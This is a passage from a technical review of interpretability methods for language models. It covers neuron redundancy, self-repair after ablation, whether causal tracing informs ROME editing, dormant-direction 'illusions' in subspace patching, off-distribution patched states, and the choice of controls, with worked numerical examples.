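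Neurons at a single position can also be redundant. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons at the last prompt token and set them to the values they take when the question only asks who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the final one ("Scar"), which never happened with random neurons.

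Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data. When a model is unsure, many small changes can alter its preference, so a successful patch is weaker evidence about the role of any one component.

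Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation of how the networks compute simple logical functions. Several circuits, or sets of connected components, could meet the usual criteria for explaining the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices of method in circuit analysis and concludes that the evidence does not hold up when those choices change.

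### When other components compensate

Removing a component doesn't always show whether it is necessary, because the rest of the model can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on factual prompts that it could complete. They replaced one attention layer's output at the last position with its output from other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the right answer than it normally does.

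Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, compensated in another way by lowering it less when an attention layer that supports this token was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the right token's score at the read-out. They defined self-repair as

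self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better with the head removed.

Part of the compensation requires no other component to change its output. Before the read-out, the model divides the final state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a head often makes the state shorter, so the division leaves all remaining contributions larger. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the removal,

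change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, the rescaling ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling alone has made up for 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair.

Heads that suppress a name in GPT-2 small also contribute to self-repair. Removing the three Name Movers reduces support for the correct name, so these heads suppress it less. Two of them account for 39% of the self-repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023).

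Layers counteract one another even without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers' additions to the residual stream tended to point in partly opposite directions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. Typical cosine similarities were −0.15 to −0.3. A layer's correction also depended on the strength of the previous layer's addition. A state patched in from one layer may therefore contain something that the next layer normally removes.

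These reversals were especially frequent at numbers, punctuation and line breaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had 12.4 on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". The word "assistant" also had many reversals. Many of the experiments on chat models patch such tokens at the end of the template, where the effect of changing a single layer may be hard to interpret.

One remedy is to remove the component under study while holding later components at their original outputs. This isolates the component's direct effect, and comparing it with the full effect shows how much the later components compensate for the removal. Kamath and colleagues did something similar when they fixed the attention weights of the other heads.

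### Finding a fact and editing it

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, that layer should also be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to apply their editing method, ROME. ROME changes the output matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and scored the edits by

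rewrite score = (*p*ₐ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ and *p*ₐ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The scores varied little, so there was little for tracing to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But the finding also held for other measures of success, for a second dataset and for GPT-2 XL. When the researchers changed the goal from inserting a false fact to erasing or strengthening a true one, tracing still explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variation.

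Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which states carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so. Their result concerns layers and doesn't discredit tracing as a way to find token positions, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

Hochman and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. If a name must pass through several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. This fits the paths they found, but they didn't test it with editing experiments.

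### Dormant directions

Replacing a whole hidden state can transfer several kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch only one direction in it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can create a route the model does not normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that turns a number *x* into three hidden values and then outputs *x* again:

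(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*) and *y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The number reaches the output only through *h*₃. The value *h*₁ varies with the input but has no effect, and *h*₂ could have an effect but is always 0. Now suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patched state is

(1, 0, 1) + [(5 − 1)/√2] × **v** = (3, 2, 1)

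and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, yet it never touched *h*₃. It used the variation in *h*₁ to switch on *h*₂.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The heads that steer the Name Movers pass on which of the two names came first. The researchers trained a direction to transfer this order between prompts, once inside the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last position. The percentages show how much of the model's preference for the correct name the patch removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

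| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's output matrix maps the disconnected part of the MLP direction to zero, so that part can't influence anything by itself. Yet removing it eliminated most of the effect. Patching the MLP's entire vector even strengthened the correct answer slightly. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, with the disconnected part defined there as the part that doesn't affect the Name Movers' queries. The researchers could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of one is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

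Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. In their view, information often lies in combinations of neurons, and these combinations can include directions that don't affect later components. They also argue that the test rejects good explanations. When they applied it to *h*₃ itself in the small network, removing the disconnected part gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

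That calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than 1. The formula for patching along a direction assumes a length of 1, so the remaining part has to be rescaled, and the output is then 5 again. But the same is true of the misleading direction **v**, so we can't use this network to tell whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating its hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

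Wu and colleagues also object that, in GPT-2, the patch inside the MLP changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the problems. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so one that removes nearly half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The two sides largely agree on the geometry. Patching the entire MLP vector did not transfer the order of the names, and this result matters most for the question of location.

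The same mechanism may help explain why editing works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. So the edit can work through a dormant route in an MLP that doesn't store the fact.

### States the model never produces

A patched state may combine values that never occur together in ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a circle of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, √2 × *r* from its centre. They also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search and adding the average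 difference between two groups of states, shift states away from those seen in ordinary runs.

The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. It can mislead if it activates components that are silent on all natural inputs. In one of their examples, a network assigns a state to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes

max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

Class A contains the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network computes three units from each state, and the third unit is 0 for all four states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first state of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network assigns to class A, as intended. But it does so through the third unit, which is now 0.5 while the other two are 0, whereas natural members of class A activate one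 of the other two.

Zhao and colleagues built their harmfulness and refusal directions from differences of this kind. Their results may still be right, but changing the answer doesn't rule out such a route. Grant and colleagues add that a shift may have no visible effect in one context and change the answer in another, so experimenters should repeat an intervention in several contexts.

One possible remedy is to add a penalty, while training the directions to patch, for patched states that are far from natural states with the same intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the patched states more natural without lowering the success rate. In small artificial tasks, directions trained this way also transferred better to new classes. A smaller distance from natural states makes it less likely that a patch works through a hidden route, but doesn't rule it out.

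*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, checks for unnatural states during patching. It records the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of a component's ordinary activations and measures how far a patched activation *a* lies from them:

*D* = √[(*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*)]

It flags activations with *D* above 2 by default and treats them as a problem if the patch also has a sizeable effect. But for normally distributed vectors with *d* entries, ordinary activations have a *D* of around √*d*, or 64 when *d* = 4,096. A sensible threshold would be based on the distances of natural activations in the same component.

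### Controls

The most common control, patching randomly chosen components, can be too easy to pass. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B about capital cities and selected 12 neurons at the last prompt token. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 values with those from questions about other countries changed nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so the model depended on them but did not use them to distinguish between countries.

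Patching from a donor with the wrong content can also show how much of a successful patch's effect comes from disruption alone. In the Lion King experiment, patching the 12 neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the correct answer's lead by 85 to 92%, depending on the model. The matching donor reduced it by 152 to 189%. A reduction above 100% reverses the preference. Roughly half of the effect therefore did not require the right intermediate answer. Wessel used both kinds of control, comparing each patch with one from a prompt that had the same rule but different words, and with patches to an equal number of heads outside the circuit.

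The result of a necessity test depends on the replacement value too, as the capital-city neurons show. If there are alternative routes, the experimenter also has to disable them together, because one can make up for the loss of another.

Hochman and colleagues repeated their path search with a different corruption, giving skipped layers the most recent state from the path instead of the state of another person's name. The new paths had similar lengths, but in LLaMA they ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The researchers suspect that the conflicting name had forced the model to complete the fact earlier. The layer where a path ends therefore depends partly on which corruption the experiment uses.

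Several misleading results hold up on fresh prompts, which test whether a finding extends beyond the examples used to obtain it. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its effect with new names, objects and sentence templates. Yavuz's 12 neurons also reduced the lead by 24% on ten new capital-city questions. Patching the entire MLP vector exposed the problem in the first case, and using a donor with different content exposed it in the second.
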